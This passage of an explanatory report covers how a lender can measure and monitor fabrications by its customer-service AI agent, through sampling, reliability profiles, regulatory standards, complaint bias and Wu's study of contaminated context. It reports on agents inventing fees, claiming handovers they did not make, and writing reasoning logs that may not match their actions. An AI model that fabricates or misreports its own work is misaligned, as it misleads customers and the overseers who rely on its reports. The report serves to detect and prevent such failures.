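The overall fabrication rate is less clear. If the true rate is 3%, the lender would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the top of the interval below 4%. It should choose the sample size before drawing a new sample, because a team that keeps adding conversations until the top of the interval falls below 4% will sometimes pass an agent whose true rate is higher.

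On unanswerable questions, repairing the handover tool would remove the five false handovers but still leave a fabrication rate of 12%. The stricter instructions the lender tried earlier would lower the rate to 7% but raise needless abstentions and escalations from 14% to 30%, well over the limit. If the lender had limited only fabrications, it might have adopted those instructions without noticing that increase.

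The lender may be able to release a narrower version of the agent that answers questions about opening times and passes everything else to staff. The lender would need separate results for that version, because the rates in the table describe a different mix of questions.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

A test result applies to one version of an agent at one time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft circulated for comment, proposes a standard document for recording such results. It was written partly because US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

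Each Profile would cover one deployment, including the model version, harness, tools, access rights, hosting and responsible owner. The company would specify the agent's use, degree of independence, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls, and claim that the agent works reliably under those conditions. The lender might claim that its agent answers existing customers' questions, reads their accounts and opens cases, but never changes a balance.

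The Profile would also list *floors*, minimum results that a version must reach however good its average is. The company sets them before the tests and cannot issue a Profile for a version that fails any safety floor, so Version A would not get one.

The draft has three levels of assurance:

- At Level 1, the company compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs a test.
- At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment.
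- At Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests.

The whole Profile takes the lowest level given to any part of the claim. If an outside assessor tested everything except the lender's controls, which the lender had only described in a document, the Profile would stay at Level 1.

Under the draft, the agent also counts as more independent than the lender's settings suggest if staff approve every refusal notice within seconds and never change one. The lender could measure how well staff check the notices by putting an invented missed payment into some test notices and counting how many they catch.

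Each Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. These normally include a new area of use, a riskier type of action, the loss of an important control, and any change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour tested. Even a minor model update can meet the last condition. GPT-6 Luna, for example, made more factual errors after an update meant to change its tone. The lender therefore needs its supplier to announce updates, or a Profile could become void without the lender knowing.

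The draft is mostly about whether agents stay within their permitted actions, so the lender would have to write its own minimum standards for avoiding false statements.

### What Singapore, Australia and AIUC-1 ask for

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on AI agents to its technical standard for government on June 4. AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company reproduced the July 15, 2026 text in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The two compare with the Singapore guidance as follows:

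| | IMDA | Digital Transformation Agency | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any company, voluntarily | Australian government agencies | Companies that want a certificate |
| Hallucination tests | Compare answers with known answers or source documents, and check that the app declines questions outside its subject | None by name, but agencies must test agents and can compare outputs with known answers | Outside experts test at least every three months |
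| Limits | Each company sets its own before testing | No figure in the evaluation statement | No pass mark in the testing requirement |
| After release | Test again on a schedule, after user feedback and after significant changes | Monitor continuously and re-validate periodically | Approve important changes and plan for costly hallucinations; regular monitoring of outputs is optional |

The lender could not learn from any of the three whether a fabrication rate of 3.0% is acceptable. IMDA explains that no universal limit can work because a medical app needs higher accuracy than an app for general enquiries. This is reasonable, but customers can therefore learn little from compliance alone about how often an agent makes things up. They would need to see the rate and how the company measured it.

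Singapore's guidance is the closest to the audit described here. It covers search and answering separately and describes KnowOrNot, a government tool that removes one piece of information at a time to see whether the model still answers. But the guidance focuses on tests before release and leaves agents to future versions. IMDA also underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 IMDA states, which give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

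In Australia, agencies must check that agents pass accurate inputs to their tools, which could catch a repayment date that the customer never gave. But the only performance alerts the Digital Transformation Agency suggests by name are for processor use, token use and delays, so an agent could invent fees without triggering any of them. The main technical standard, which still applies, may fill some of these gaps.

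Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants agents to produce reasoning logs that people can audit, but AIUC advises against relying on them because a model's written reasoning may not match what it did. AIUC prefers records of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, approvals and results. Its advice is better for checking an agent's reports of its own work, for the same reason that the harness should write the action log.

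AIUC-1 requires companies to define which changes need approval, including a new model or a major change to the instructions. For other changes, AIUC's example threshold is a 10% shift in test performance. That would be too high for the lender. The share of conversations without a fabrication could fall from 97% to 88% without reaching the threshold, even though the share with a fabrication would have quadrupled from 3% to 12%.

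myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of one AIUC-1 requirement, marks the quarterly test as mandatory and expects a report on methods, findings and repairs. A customer considering a certified agent should ask for that report.

AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in this kind of testing. According to Fortune (2025), it raised $15 million to build an insurance, audit and certification business for AI agents. AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificates, while accredited outside auditors assess the controls. Certification income could tempt it to pass weak agents. Insurance might discourage that if AIUC bears some of the losses when a certified agent fails.

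### Monitoring after release

Suppose the lender fixes its agent, releases it and reviews 200 random conversations a month. If the fabrication rate is 3%, reviewers should find about six with a fabrication. At that rate, an alarm set to go off at 12 or more would do so by chance only once every four or five years. But if the true rate doubled to 6%, the alarm would go off in only about half the months. Random review is slow to detect such a change, but it is the best way to estimate the rate that customers face.

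The lender can detect some problems sooner with a fixed set of test questions. It should rerun the relevant questions after every change to the model, instructions, documents or tools. A new fee schedule mainly affects the questions about fees, while a new model could affect all of them. A small weekly run can catch changes the supplier did not announce. The lender also has to update the expected answers when its fees change, or the test will count correct answers as errors.

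Teams can detect a change in the agent's behavior from its rate of abstention and escalation, without grading any replies. In the earlier example, the agent abstained or escalated on 3,310 of 20,000 questions a month, or about 770 a week. Suppose a model update makes it guess on half of the unanswerable questions it used to decline. The weekly count would fall to about 700, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. The random review would find only about three more bad answers a month, so detecting the problem that way could take much longer.

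A rise needs investigation too, because the search step may have stopped finding documents. Neither shift proves that the agent has become worse. Customers may be asking different questions after a change in fees, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations. The lender should also check its case system every day for the escalations the agent claims to have made.

### Why complaints can fall while fabrications rise

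Because customers report only the errors they notice, they might report 30% of obvious fabrications but only 1% of convincing ones. Suppose the lender then updates its model:

| Per month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fabrications | 100 | 20 |
| Convincing fabrications | 500 | 800 |
| **All fabrications** | **600** | **820** |
| Complaints about obvious fabrications | 30 | 6 |
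| Complaints about convincing fabrications | 5 | 8 |
| **All complaints** | **35** | **14** |

Complaints fall by 60% while fabrications rise by 37%. A manager who saw only the complaints would call the update a success. Reviewing a random sample of conversations avoids this bias, but at 200 conversations a month, detecting a rise this small would take many months.

The lender should still read every complaint, since a single one can reveal a critical error that a random sample would probably miss. The lender can then search the logs for other customers who received the same false statement.

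### Tracing fabrications to their causes

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that automated checks had not reported in a usable form. Wu traced the four that involved fabrication to contaminated context, meaning the system had put misleading material where the agent expected information.

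In the first case, a damaged character in a saved note caused a request to fail, and the software stored the resulting error messages as if they were findings from the notes. A model then looked for connections among these findings and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel.

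In another case, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third case, a model received an unlabeled list of real research papers and announced a software release that had not happened.

The remaining case fits the explanation less well. After a model call failed, an ordinary script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The evidence that contaminated context leads models to fabricate therefore comes from three incidents in one system. Wu and an AI assistant ran that system together and also classified its failures, without independent reviewers.

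The context is still a sensible place to start looking for a cause. Wu separates what set off a failure, what spread it and what hid it. If the lender's agent quotes last year's $35 late fee, the error may have been set off by the old schedule in the document store, spread to customers by a search step that ignores dates, and hidden by a monitor that checks only whether each fee has a source. Deleting the old schedule would correct this fee, but the next outdated document could cause a similar error.

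The lender can test this explanation by asking the same question with and without the old schedule. Ten runs of each would not be enough. If the agent gave the wrong fee three times with the schedule and never without it, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. With 30 runs of each, nine wrong fees with the schedule and none without it would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

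Even if the context was contaminated, the choice of model may still matter, because another model might have reported that it had received error messages instead of findings. The lender should run the same contaminated input through other models before deciding that only the software around the model needs to change.

Wu's study also supports having people read what the agent sends. People reading the output as users found about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automated tests passed during most of the incidents. This share partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, because a failure that the tests caught would not have counted as silent. In a review of 15 incidents, the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13. The lender's fixed questions are likely to miss new kinds of failure too.

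Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu discovered that 67 automated checks had passed for months without testing anything. The lender can test for this by planting a known fabrication in a test conversation and seeing whether the alert goes off.
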